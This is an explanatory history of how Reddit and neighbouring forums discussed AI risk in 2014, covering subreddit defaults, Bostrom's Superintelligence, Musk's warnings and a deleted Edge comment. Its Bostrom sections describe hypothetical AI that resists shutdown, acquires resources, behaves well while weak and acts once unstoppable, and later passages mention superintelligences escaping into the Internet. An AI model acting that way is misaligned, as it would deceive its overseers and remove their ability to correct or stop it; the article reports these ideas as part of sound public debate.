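# How Reddit discussed AI risk in 2014: Superintelligence, Musk's warnings and Hawking's warning

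## How Reddit worked in 2014 and where AI risk could be discussed

In July 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how machines far more capable than people could endanger humanity, and he later took questions about it on Reddit. In October Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, compared work on artificial intelligence (AI) to "summoning the demon". In November Reddit users saved another warning from Musk that had disappeared from a different website. On 2 December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race.

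Reddit, which opened in 2005, is a website where people post links and short texts for other users to vote on and discuss. By early 2014 it had more than 112 million visitors a month, according to *Evolution of Reddit* (Singer, Flöck and colleagues, 2014), a study of almost 60 million posts. Users had split the site into thousands of forums, called subreddits, each on one subject and with a name that starts with r/. Depending on the subreddit, a warning about AI could reach a few hundred people or millions.

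### Votes, moderators and the front page

Anyone with an account could raise a post with an upvote or lower it with a downvote. Reddit's software ranked posts by votes and age, so newer posts could overtake older ones. In *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) logged what 309 volunteers did on the site between August 2015 and July 2016. They found that users were about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth. Browsing fell sharply after the 25th post, where the first page ended. Early votes helped a post reach more readers, who could push it higher still, while a post without them could sink almost unseen.

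Users also voted on comments, which led to the "ask me anything" session, or AMA. A guest opened a thread, proved their identity and answered questions in the comments, where votes moved popular questions to the top. The subreddit r/IAmA had been dedicated to AMAs since 2009, but other subreddits also held them.

Volunteer moderators ran each subreddit. They set its rules, deleted posts and banned users, and ordinary users could not vote them out. Morris explained in *How Reddit solved its moderator crisis with an extreme makeover* that a person became a moderator by founding a subreddit or being invited by an existing moderator, and that only someone who had joined the team earlier could remove them.

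Reddit's staff controlled the list of default subreddits, which they had introduced in October 2011 with 20 subreddits and expanded to 25 by early 2014. Reddit subscribed every new account to the defaults and used them to fill the front page for visitors who had not logged in. Users could change their subscriptions, but most never dropped the defaults, according to The Daily Dot's *Reddit’s r/technology has apparently been blocking Tesla links for months*. Subreddits outside the list depended mostly on people who went looking for them. The r/all page ranked posts from every subreddit, but it accounted for only 4.8% of the page views that Glenski and colleagues logged, compared with 23.6% for the front page.

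### r/technology loses its place

r/technology, a default subreddit with about five million subscribers, was the obvious place for news about AI. In late March 2014 its users discovered that a filter had been deleting almost every post with "Tesla" in the headline for about three months. One moderator defended the filter by arguing that battery cars were no more "technology" than other cars. Another conceded that it had obvious flaws, and the moderators switched it off. By then users had taken their complaints to other subreddits, including r/Futurology, a smaller forum for speculation about the future. By April a thread about the Tesla ban was the second most popular post in r/Futurology's history.

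A much longer list of banned words became public on 14 April. The user creq had spent six or seven hours guessing words and searching r/technology's headlines to see which never appeared. The Daily Dot's *Reddit mods are censoring dozens of words from r/technology posts* put the total at roughly 50, including "NSA", "net neutrality" and "Bitcoin". A moderator disputed details of creq's list but confirmed that a bot was removing headlines with politicized words. The moderator said that the team had too few active members and that posts that broke the rules could reach the front page in less than an hour.

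That excuse had some merit. r/technology had about ten moderators, or one for every 500,000 subscribers. r/Futurology had 28 moderators for 163,000 subscribers, or one for about every 5,800.

The moderators of r/technology then began removing one another, and within days Reddit took the subreddit off the default list. The Daily Dot dates the demotion to Thursday 17 April, while the news agency story on TechCentral.ie says Friday. Reddit confirmed the change to reporters on Friday, which may explain the difference. The company said it objected more to the infighting than to the filter. Its communications director, Victoria Taylor, said in the BBC's *Reddit downgrades technology community after censorship* that the moderators had "lost focus of what they were there to do".

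Reddit told the moderators that r/technology might be restored if they got past their "petty squabbles" and recruited many more active moderators, according to a message quoted in Engadget's *Reddit's tech community just got scolded, is no longer front page news*. The moderators apologized, published the filter's settings and lifted most of the bans. Reddit still left r/technology off the new list it issued in May, and there is no record of it being restored later in 2014.

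### r/Futurology becomes a default

In April, Alfonso's *Meet Reddit’s newest ‘front page’ community, r/futurology* reported that r/Futurology was about to become the 25th default, which would have filled the empty place. The claim came from one of r/Futurology's own moderators, and Reddit had not confirmed it. The subreddit did become a default, but not in the way the article had reported.

r/Futurology waited almost three more weeks. On Wednesday 7 May Reddit enlarged the list to 50 and added r/Futurology as one of more than two dozen newcomers, along with r/philosophy and r/space. Until then, the community manager Alex Angel wrote, Reddit had just swapped one subreddit for another. Most reports describe a doubling from 25. O'Neill, in *Does Reddit’s front page ruin good communities?*, counts up from 24, presumably because r/technology's place was still vacant. Morris thought the larger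 list would also weaken powerful moderators. Since December nobody had been allowed to moderate more than three defaults, and three out of 50 is half the share of three out of 25.

Becoming a default made a subreddit much larger. In *Better When It Was Smaller?*, Lin, Salehi and colleagues (2017) studied ten subreddits that Reddit had made defaults in 2013 and 2014. One of them, the odd-news forum r/NotTheOnion, had 239,805 subscribers just before it became a default on 7 May 2014 and more than three million a year later. r/Futurology was not in the study, but it became a default on the same day and so received the same stream of new accounts. If r/NotTheOnion grew at a roughly steady rate, r/Futurology probably passed a million subscribers before Musk spoke in October.

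Most of those people had not chosen it, though. Lin and colleagues also counted the users who left at least one comment in a month, and that number changed very differently across the ten subreddits. In the year after promotion, it tripled at r/DataIsBeautiful, rose by 8% at r/NoSleep, a forum for horror stories, and fell by 9% at r/Books. A subscriber count in the millions is therefore a poor guide to how many people took part.

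The newcomers also did not necessarily change what a subreddit was like. Many long-standing users thought default status would ruin a subreddit, and O'Neill reported trolls arriving at the women's forum r/TwoXChromosomes within hours of its promotion. But over a longer period, Lin and colleagues found less damage than these accounts suggest. Average comment scores in their ten subreddits dipped and then rose above their old level, complaints about bad posts became slightly rarer, and the language did not drift toward that of the rest of Reddit. Users did, however, concentrate in a smaller share of the threads. If r/Futurology followed the same pattern, its long-standing users kept their habits while a few big stories took up more of everyone's attention.

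When Musk and Hawking gave their warnings that autumn and winter, someone who opened Reddit without an account could see a popular r/Futurology thread about them on the front page, but apparently not one from r/technology. Although r/technology had far more subscribers, its total of five million overstates its reach by then. The BBC noted that r/technology would become much less visible even to account holders who had never edited their subscriptions, and that activity in r/politics had dropped steeply after a similar demotion in 2013. Other defaults, such as r/news and r/philosophy, were also open to the subject, but r/Futurology's stated purpose, "evidence-based speculation about the development of humanity, technology, and civilization", fitted it best.

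It was not a gloomy place. As of April 2014, eight of its ten most popular posts were weekly picture summaries of science news, which one reader described enjoying over coffee on a lazy Sunday morning.

### Luke Muehlhauser's session in 2012

AI risk, the idea that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, had come up on r/Futurology two years before Bostrom's book. In August 2012 the subreddit held an AMA with Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, a Californian nonprofit working on what it called Friendly AI, meaning AI that would remain beneficial to people even after becoming more intelligent than them. Muehlhauser invited questions on that research, on forecasting and on the "Singularity", a hypothetical point at which machines overtake human intelligence and change accelerates beyond prediction. The institute has since renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute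 (MIRI), and the online copy of its *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) uses the new name even in Muehlhauser's introduction to the AMA. The newsletter reports that the AMA received 2,150 comments and 1,329 upvotes.

That was a remarkable turnout for r/Futurology at the time. Spurlock (2012) announced the session on LessWrong, a forum whose members already followed the institute's work. According to a commenter on *Luke is doing an AMA on Reddit*, r/Futurology had recently tripled from about 6,000 subscribers, partly because another subreddit had featured one of its threads. That would make about 18,000 subscribers, or one comment for every eight or nine of them. Many of the questioners were probably not subscribers, since Reddit's front page had carried an announcement of the session.

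The LessWrong users were pleased by the exposure and taken aback by the questions. One saw "a huge inferential distance" between their own circle and other enthusiasts for the future, meaning that too many steps of background argument separated the two groups for a short answer to get across. The same user hoped that the gap between futurists and the general public was not just as wide. Another was glad that the guest was not Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known writer, because questions from people who had not read his essays had sometimes gone badly. A third thought Muehlhauser had done a great job of bridging the gap. The subreddit had perhaps 18,000 subscribers at the time. By the time of Musk's and Hawking's warnings, r/Futurology had a far larger audience, most of it subscribed automatically.

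### What votes and comments can show

The comments from 2012 are at least evidence that people wanted to ask Muehlhauser something. The 1,329 upvotes are harder to interpret, as are all vote totals from 2014. An upvote moves a post up a list, and a user might upvote a headline about Hawking out of alarm or fondness for him, without holding any view about AI.

Many voters do not open the article, either. Volunteers in a study by Glenski and colleagues voted on 41,540 posts, 73% of them without first viewing the content or the comments on Reddit. The volunteers were self-selected, they voted in 2015 and 2016 rather than 2014, and some may have read a story elsewhere before voting. Still, upvotes on a news story are better evidence that the headline caught people's attention than that the story persuaded them.

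Singer and colleagues found that image posts collected about 85% of all votes on submissions at the end of 2012, while text posts written for Reddit itself collected about 8% of the votes and half of the comments. An article about AI competed for votes with jokes and photographs, so a modest score didn't necessarily mean that users were indifferent to the subject.

Commenters were a minority of Reddit's users, who were themselves unlike the general public. The BBC described the site as particularly popular with men aged 18 to 30. When Singer and colleagues surveyed users in late 2013, 78% said they seldom or never submitted anything, and only 32% said they commented often. The survey probably overstates how active the typical user was, because its 969 respondents volunteered through two subreddits, one of them devoted to discussing Reddit, whose members like answering questionnaires. Glenski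 and colleagues state that views on Reddit are not broadly representative of the general public.

This history is also limited by its sources, which are press reports, participants' own publications, other forums and research with Reddit data, not the threads themselves. A reporter who quotes three comments out of a thousand usually picks the lively ones, and moderators had already removed some posts before reporters saw them. During the r/technology affair, a user called SamSlate plotted how often "NSA" had appeared in the subreddit's headlines over the previous year. The term appeared often from June to August 2013, when the first stories from Edward Snowden's leaked documents came out, and then abruptly disappeared. A bot was deleting users' posts on the subject, but anyone who saw only the headlines would have concluded that they had lost interest in surveillance.

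## Bostrom's Superintelligence and the AMAs of 2014

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a machine could wipe out humanity without any malice, by being very good at pursuing a goal it had been given. He directed the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied threats to human survival. By "superintelligence" he meant a system that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. His best-known example of how one could go wrong is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible.

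### How the paper-clip machine becomes dangerous

Bostrom's argument begins with the claim that machines may exceed human intelligence. He also considered genetic enhancement, links between brains and computers, and digital copies of particular brains, but he thought AI the most plausible route. People can copy software, edit it and give it more memory, which is hard to do with a brain. He also did not think human intelligence was close to any natural limit. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, Brundage (2015) recounted a comparison Bostrom took from Yudkowsky, that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence.

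Bostrom then argued that the last stretch could be fast. He expressed the speed at which a system's intelligence grows as a fraction:

rate of growth = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While human programmers make most of the improvements, the effort grows slowly. Beyond what Bostrom called the crossover point, the system makes most of the improvements itself, so every gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next one. If recalcitrance stays constant and effort rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and the system improves at a steady pace.

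Bostrom allowed for a slow transition but wanted people to take a faster one seriously, especially because a project far enough ahead of its rivals might be able to impose its goals on the whole world. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, described the paper-clip machine at this stage. It starts by collecting clips, works out that it could get more if it were smarter, and tries to improve its own algorithm.

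Bostrom used the orthogonality thesis to explain why such an intelligent machine might never decide that paper clips aren't worth the trouble. The thesis, which he had set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If intelligence is skill at achieving goals, then more of it makes the machine better at getting paper clips but gives it no reason to want something else, even if it understands that people find its goal absurd. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) stressed the word "could" in Bostrom's defense of the thesis, which relies on the idea that someone *could* program an AI with stable, overwhelming final goals. The thesis alone therefore doesn't make a paper-clip machine likely, but it does mean we can't assume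 that a superintelligence would be wise and kind.

The danger comes from combining it with the instrumental convergence thesis, which is the claim that certain sub-goals will usually help an agent whatever its final goal is: staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged, becoming smarter, developing better technology and acquiring resources. For the paper-clip machine, being switched off would mean fewer clips, so anyone who can reach the switch is an obstacle. Human bodies are also made of atoms that could become clips. In a September interview, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), Bostrom said that most possible final goals seem to have similar implications if the agent is powerful enough.

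That "most" is a strong claim, and an example with an unlimited goal can't prove it. A machine that had to make only a million clips would seem to have a reason to stop. Bostrom argued in the book that even this machine could never be completely certain it had made exactly a million, and might keep using resources to check.

If all this is right, people have to solve the control problem before they build a superintelligence, because afterward the machine would have reasons to prevent repairs. Bostrom uses that term for the problem of making a superintelligence do what its makers would want. Testing might not help much. In a passage reproduced as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom imagined decades in which driverless trucks crash and military drones fire at innocent civilians, and better engineering makes such accidents rarer. People then conclude that smarter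 systems are safer. But a system with a bad goal would have good reason to behave well while it was weak and to act on its plan only when nobody could stop it.

When the September interviewer asked about pulling the plug, Bostrom asked in return whether the other great apes would stand a much better chance against us if every human had an off-switch on the back of the neck. He had no finished solution, but he counted it as a little progress that researchers now knew several plausible-looking approaches would fail. His colleague Stuart Armstrong gave the example of an AI told to keep people "safe and happy" that entombs everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

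### From Oxford to Musk's followers

Oxford University Press published the book in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States in September. On 3 August, Musk recommended it on Twitter and added, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In a second tweet, he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, but said it was "increasingly probable" that they were. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main software.

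Users retweeted and favorited the first message thousands of times, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*. For about a month, then, many Americans who heard of the book knew it mainly from Musk's tweets and journalists' explanations of them. In *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, Pasick fairly explained how harmless goals could go wrong, using the example of a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi. But the article ended with Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that tortures simulations of everyone who failed to help create it. That has very little to do with Bostrom's argument, in which the machine has no ill will toward anyone.

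Musk also sounded more certain than Bostrom. In September, Bostrom complained that some reviewers wrongly said he had a strong opinion about timing.

In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom was deliberately loose about when human-level machine intelligence would arrive. A survey of leading AI researchers put the chance of it by 2050 at 50%, and he thought it could come much sooner or very much later.

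Some of the press treated Musk's confidence as evidence in itself. The Christian Science Monitor quoted a Mashable writer who suggested Musk might have "rare insight" into where AI was going, and mentioned his investment in an AI company, Vicarious. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, had called Vicarious "mostly hype" when asked about it on Reddit in May. The attention still lasted, and *Superintelligence* became a New York Times best-seller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015).

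### What researchers told Reddit

In May 2014, before Bostrom's book came out, his colleagues Anders Sandberg and Andrew Snyder-Beattie held an AMA on r/science, which the news site The Conversation organized. One user, with the recent film *Transcendence* in mind, asked how they rated the threat from AI. Sandberg (2014), in *From human extinction to super intelligence, two futurists explain*, answered that it was "potentially a very nasty risk" but that there was also a decent chance of AI being a good thing. Sandberg added that even a provably safe design would not be enough, because everybody would still have to adopt it. Sandberg ranked nuclear war as the biggest direct threat and placed AI further in the future. Snyder-Beattie thought the world spent too little on every existential risk, and that the problem was worse with AI because some people did not take the risk seriously at all.

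Bostrom's AMA, on r/science on 24 September, received little coverage outside Reddit. The Conversation also organized that one, but its note on the session mentions only that Bostrom talked about "developing artificial intelligence and related topics". By contrast, Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* that Hawking's AMA the following year was "all over today's world news".

LeCun took questions on r/MachineLearning, a forum for machine-learning researchers, on 15 May. One user asked whether Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI was premature or worth the time. LeCun replied that machines intelligent enough to present an existential risk were still very far away, so there was time to work out how to deal with them, but that people should take the problem very seriously, as they had with biotechnology and nuclear technology. In another answer he predicted that AI would arrive gradually,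 not "one day out of the blue", and would be about as disruptive as indoor plumbing, vaccines or the car.

FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, a long selection for people who work with machine learning, omits all of this. It does include LeCun's advice not to be fooled by anyone who claims to have solved artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. He suggested asking such people for their error rates on MNIST or ImageNet, two standard image recognition tests.

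That omission is a reason for caution about the AMA that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, held in November. Neither KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014) nor its *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (2014) reports a question about dangerous AI. Someone may still have asked one, since both articles are selections from the AMA for technical readers.

Hinton was optimistic about what the technology would do. A DeepMind system that learned a sorting procedure had convinced him, for the first time, that neural networks would manage real reasoning "in the not too distant future". He also expected that within five years a program would be able to watch a YouTube video and tell a story about it. Almost nine years later he left Google and began warning of existential dangers, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm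 on AI*. LeCun moved the other way, at least in tone, and by 2023 was calling the threat "preposterously ridiculous", according to Taylor (2023) in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*.

### The objection that AI was too limited

The most common objection to Bostrom in 2014 was that existing AI was nowhere near good enough to worry about. It came up at once in *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014), a discussion of the book that began on MetaFilter on 16 September. MetaFilter is a separate site from Reddit, so the thread doesn't represent Reddit's views. A user called Segundus wrote that artificial general intelligence "has basically got nowhere". Another, serif, pointed out that chess software plays better than any human but isn't killing people or copying itself, because its designers made it only to play chess.

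Bostrom agreed about the state of the technology, saying in the September interview that most existing systems were specialized. Brundage argued that critics who focused on those limits had missed the book's point. Even if superintelligence was decades away or more, making it safe could be so hard that research should begin now.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a distant danger can wait. It is a weaker reply to zabuni, another MetaFilter user, who doubted that early research would achieve anything when people understood so little about thinking. Brundage conceded that nobody could put Bostrom's better solutions into practice soon. But the book had shown why many obvious safeguards would fail, which is some evidence that early work can be useful.

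Other critics accepted that machines might become very intelligent but questioned how quickly it would happen. On MetaFilter, burnmp3s expected that a program that kept rewriting itself would get stuck long before it became superintelligent. roystgnr answered that the improvement didn't need to be infinite, because a machine that thought as well as its designers but a thousand times faster would be significant enough.

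Brundage collected more developed versions of the same doubt. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, with no single place to improve it, so one project was unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology makes it progress much faster, which fits poorly with a formula in which progress rises in proportion to effort. Yoshua Bengio, another leading neural-network researcher, suggested that AI progress might stall as problems became exponentially more complex, which in Bostrom's terms would be a sharp rise in recalcitrance. Brundage thought the book "hardly settles the issue". This disagreement matters more than the one about dates, because if progress is gradual, as LeCun expected, people can correct mistakes along the way and much less depends on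 solving the control problem in advance.

In roughly the first hour on MetaFilter, the comment with the most favorites (44) was an excerpt from a comic story about aliens who can't believe that humans are made of meat. The most popular serious comment had 15. Its writer, aubilenon, was more worried about corporations, political parties and the NSA than about AI, because they already pursued goals only loosely related to people's well-being.

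Only one commenter in that hour, dgaicun, mentioned reading the book. dgaicun was more than halfway through and had been most disturbed by "mindcrime", the possibility that a superintelligence could simulate conscious people in enormous numbers, experiment on them and then delete them.

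## Musk's "summoning the demon" remark and the deleted comment that Reddit users saved

Musk, who had recommended Bostrom's book in August, spoke about AI again on 24 October 2014, at a centenary event for the aeronautics and astronautics department of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). An audience member asked whether he planned to enter the field and whether he thought AI was close to ready for general use.

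He answered neither question directly. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*, he said that people should be very careful about artificial intelligence, and that if he had to guess at the biggest existential threat (a threat to humanity's survival), "it's probably that". He was "increasingly inclined to think" there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international, to stop people doing something very foolish. "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," he said, adding that in the stories where a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, it "doesn't work out".

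The questioner joked that there would be no HAL 9000, the murderous computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, going to Mars. Musk replied that HAL was a puppy dog by comparison. Musk then had to ask the next person to repeat her question because he was still thinking about AI, as Kramer (2014) reported in Live Science's *Elon Musk: Artificial Intelligence Is Humanity's 'Biggest Existential Threat'*.

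Musk had been thinking about AI risk for a while. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, he had joined its advisory board several months earlier.

### The proposal and the metaphor

Apart from the demon remark, Musk's answer was a cautious policy proposal. He was "inclined" toward "some" oversight, "maybe" at two levels of government, and he did not say what regulators should look at or be able to forbid. Reporters made the proposal sound firmer. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote that Musk had called for an international regulatory framework, but only near the end of the short article. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* reported Musk's inclination as an opinion that governments need to begin regulating. A newspaper story reproduced on the Oxford Martin School's website,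 *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*, opens with Musk calling AI the "biggest existential threat there is" and omits his "probably", which appears in the full quotation a few lines down.

The man with the pentagram goes wrong by being too sure he can control the demon, which makes the metaphor a version of Bostrom's control problem. It fits Bostrom's paper-clip machine less well, because that machine isn't malicious as a demon is. Musk had given a better illustration about two weeks before, at a Vanity Fair conference, when he imagined a program for getting rid of spam that decides the best way is to get rid of humans. *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014) covered that remark.

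The demon metaphor also fits badly with the proposal for some oversight. If nobody can control what they summon, regulators would have to prevent the summoning altogether.

Some researchers thought the image did harm. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher whom Inverse interviewed, was exasperated by it and wanted people to talk about AI's effects on jobs and privacy.

How Reddit users reacted to the remark is much harder to establish. The Daily Dot had followed the r/technology affair closely in the spring, but its coverage of Musk's answer at MIT didn't mention Reddit, and neither did Kramer's or Kedmey's.

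A discussion survives on Slashdot, but that is a separate technology news site with its own users, so it can't replace the missing Reddit threads. Slashdot's *Elon Musk Warns Against Unleashing Artificial Intelligence "Demon"* (2014) drew 583 comments, starting on 27 October. Some users joked about the metaphor, and one objected that you do not use holy water to summon a demon. A more serious commenter, i kan reed, argued that a machine would need a motive to wipe out humanity, and that people have such motives only because they evolved to compete for scarce resources. Someone replied that humans had wiped out countless species just by destroying their habitats, which is close to Bostrom's answer.

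Slashdot's summary had quoted Musk's call for oversight in full, and a few users responded to it. Art Popp thought strong AI was too far off to matter, and said legislators could be trusted with engineering rules once they could all tell Guyana from Guinea. tulcod argued that regulation would leave AI work to hobbyists and terrorists. cbhacking, who thought AI was inevitable, suggested that Musk give some of his billions to MIRI.

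### The comment on Edge.org

Three weeks after Musk spoke at MIT, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier responded to the fears that Musk and Hawking had raised. He had been reading news reports about them, and discussed them for an hour with John Brockman, who ran Edge.org, a site for conversations among scientists and writers. Brockman published the resulting essay, *The Myth Of AI*, on 14 November. Lanier (2014) accepted that techniques such as face recognition and machine translation were useful, but argued that talk of a superior new being was religion in technical language. He said such talk hid the people whose work the systems depended on, such as the translators who supplied examples without being paid.

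Lanier also thought it misdirected fear. He argued that if someone worked out how to print cheap drones that kill people, it would make little difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an algorithm sent them out, because the thing to control would be the drones.

Brockman invited replies of up to 500 words, and within days one from Musk appeared under the essay. He wrote that progress in AI was "incredibly fast" and "close to exponential", and that he did not mean "narrow AI" built for particular tasks. He said people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in January, had no idea how fast it was. "The risk of something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe", he wrote, or "10 years at most". He added that the leading AI companies recognized the danger and had taken great steps on safety, but believed they could control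 digital superintelligences and keep bad ones from escaping into the Internet. "That remains to be seen," he wrote. He had made a similar point in his "summoning the demon" remark, about the man with the pentagram who is sure he can control the demon.

The comment disappeared within minutes, according to Business Insider's *Killer Robots Will Be Here Within Five Years*. Edge now lists 18 contributors under the essay, and Musk is not among them.

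The deleted comment survived in a screenshot, which SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* credit to a Reddit user called Buck-Nasty. KitGuru's *Elon Musk thinks that we should be worried about AI technology* credits an unnamed Reddit poster. The three articles are good evidence that Reddit users saved the comment, but they don't show whether users believed it. None of them names the subreddit or quotes anything that Reddit users wrote about the forecast.

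SlashGear and Business Insider published slightly different copies of the deleted comment. Both contain the same forecast, but only SlashGear's includes a sentence in which Musk calls himself "normally super pro technology" and says he had never raised the issue until recent months.

### Was it really Musk?

LessWrong users began discussing the comment within a day or so, and some doubted that it was genuine. In *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, one user asked whether anybody had seen it on Edge itself, since it would be easy to fake a picture and claim the original had been deleted. Another guessed that a crank had emailed Edge under Musk's name, and that the real Musk had then asked the site to remove the comment. That user found "10 years at most" too overconfident and inarticulate for Musk. A third pointed out that Musk had his own biography on Edge, and that the site would probably have admitted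 such a mistake.

A screenshot alone could not have settled these sensible doubts, but Musk's representatives confirmed to the technology site Recode that the words were his, as Bednar reported for redOrbit. A spokesperson explained that Musk had emailed them to Brockman and had not meant them for publication. Mashable received the same explanation, according to SlashGear. Musk planned to write something longer on the subject.

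The forecast is better evidence of what Musk thought because he wrote it in an email. He was not performing for an audience, as he may have been at MIT, and he had less reason to choose his words carefully.

Many readers never heard the explanation. Business Insider had reported that Musk posted the comment himself, and its headline was about killer robots, which the comment does not mention. LessWrong users shared a Daily Mail headline about robots killing everyone in five years, and one user noted that the comedian Stephen Colbert had made fun of Musk's warnings on television. As the five-year mark approached, Reese wrote in Entrepreneur that Musk had posted the comment and quickly deleted it, and Reese said he had no idea why.

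### The case for and against five years

Musk's best argument was his access to DeepMind as an investor. He said he had invested to keep an eye on AI rather than to make money. A LessWrong user wondered if he had been talking to Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, who also expected human-level AI much sooner than most people. When asked what DeepMind was doing that might justify alarm, another user pointed to its neural Turing machines, which combine a neural network with a memory the network can read from and write to, and to its work on systems that learn by trial and error.

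One commenter objected that sitting in on demonstrations and chatting with chief executives does not make someone an expert. The commenter, who claimed a technical background in AI, saw "massive hurdles" that would take longer than five or ten years to overcome. In this person's view, DeepMind's systems were narrow programs that took an input and produced an output, and nothing in their design could break out of anything.

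Someone else disputed the word "narrow" because DeepMind's programs could learn to solve such a wide range of problems. If the programs were also easy to control, that would be a reason to think general AI was less dangerous, rather than further away. This was a better objection to Musk than the one it answered, because fast progress alone doesn't show that AI will be dangerous.

Lanier's essay had already addressed the exponential curve, arguing that acceleration doesn't mean you will arrive soon if you don't know how far away the goal is. MIRI shared Musk's worry but was closer to Lanier on this point. Its *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), written to answer other contributors, rejected the idea that AI progress as a whole was exponential and noted that most parts of the field had no good measure of progress. In a recent survey, the median estimates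 from leading AI scientists were a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024 and a 90% chance only by 2070. The MIRI piece's author and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than those scientists did.

LessWrong's users had their own reason to be cautious about dates. One recalled that Yudkowsky had once guessed the singularity would come between 2008 and 2015.

Others worried about the effect on the public. One feared that talk of demons and nuclear weapons would turn people against AI, as some had turned against genetically modified crops, and thought Musk should have gone to researchers directly. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, thought Musk was being alarmist and invited him to dinner on 19 November with two top researchers from Facebook's AI lab, as Metz (2018) recounted in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*.

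### Musk's AMA in January 2015

On 5 January 2015, about seven weeks after the Edge comment, Musk held an AMA on Reddit. A user asked whether the technological singularity was just "hype". "The timeframe is not immediate, but we should be concerned," Musk replied, and he called for a lot more work on AI safety. In November, Business Insider had announced killer robots within five years. It headlined its story on the AMA *Robots Aren't Going To Kill Us All ... Just Yet*.

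The two statements are compatible, since five years is not immediate. But someone who read only the AMA would not have guessed that Musk had recently given ten years as the outer limit.

AI was one topic among many. Newcomb (2015), in *Elon Musk Reveals He Likes Robots and Whiskey*, gave it a short entry between Musk's favorite drinks and his plans for Mars. SpaceNews set out to collect only the rocket questions, and they filled a long article. Musk had said in the MIT talk that he didn't think SpaceX could recover the second stage of its Falcon 9 rocket, and one questioner who had followed the talk closely asked what the rocket's flights had taught him about that.

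### November 2019 and November 2024

Musk's five-year deadline passed in November 2019 without an AI causing a catastrophe, and a LessWrong user came back to the old thread to write, "The prediction was wrong, happily!" Another pointed out that the ten-year deadline was still open. It passed in November 2024, and no superintelligence had escaped into the Internet.

The forecast failed if "seriously dangerous" meant what the rest of the comment suggests. But Musk never defined the phrase, and the person who started the LessWrong thread immediately noticed that it could cover anything from the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 to a universe of paper clips. MIRI mentioned trading algorithms that had nearly bankrupted the firm Knight Capital faster than anyone could react. If accidents of that size count, the forecast had come true before Musk made it. If he meant only that there would be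 some risk within five years, no outcome could prove him wrong.

Musk's prediction was more accurate about how fast AI would advance. He helped found OpenAI in 2015, and it released ChatGPT in 2022, well within the ten years. The chatbot could write about almost any topic a user raised. The commenters who expected only narrow systems had underestimated AI's progress.

AI has caused many smaller problems since the second deadline, some of them at Musk's own AI company, xAI. In July 2025, xAI deleted antisemitic posts by its chatbot Grok, which had also called for Hitler's return and threatened the Turkish president, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk’s xAI deletes antisemitic Grok posts* (2025). The company had failed to control what its system wrote, but this was far less serious than the danger described in the email.

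The larger argument continues. Afifi-Sabet's look back at the MIT remark, *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*, contrasted Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with the skepticism of Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. It also cited a figure that just 3% of researchers worry most about AI getting out of control, which doesn't measure how many others worry about it somewhat less.

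Musk has continued to predict when AI will reach certain milestones. The Independent's *Elon Musk claims AI will overtake humans 'in less than five years'* reports one such prediction. A LessWrong user quoted another, in which Musk said he would be surprised if there were no artificial general intelligence by 2029, and found it less compelling after Musk's previous prediction.

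## Hawking's BBC warning and the AMA questions that followed

Stephen Hawking's warning of 2 December 2014 began with a question about the software he used to speak. He had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which had left him almost unable to move, and Intel had just built him a new communication system. The British company Swiftkey had contributed a program that learned from him and suggested the words he might want next. The program was a basic form of AI, so the interviewer asked him about AI in general.

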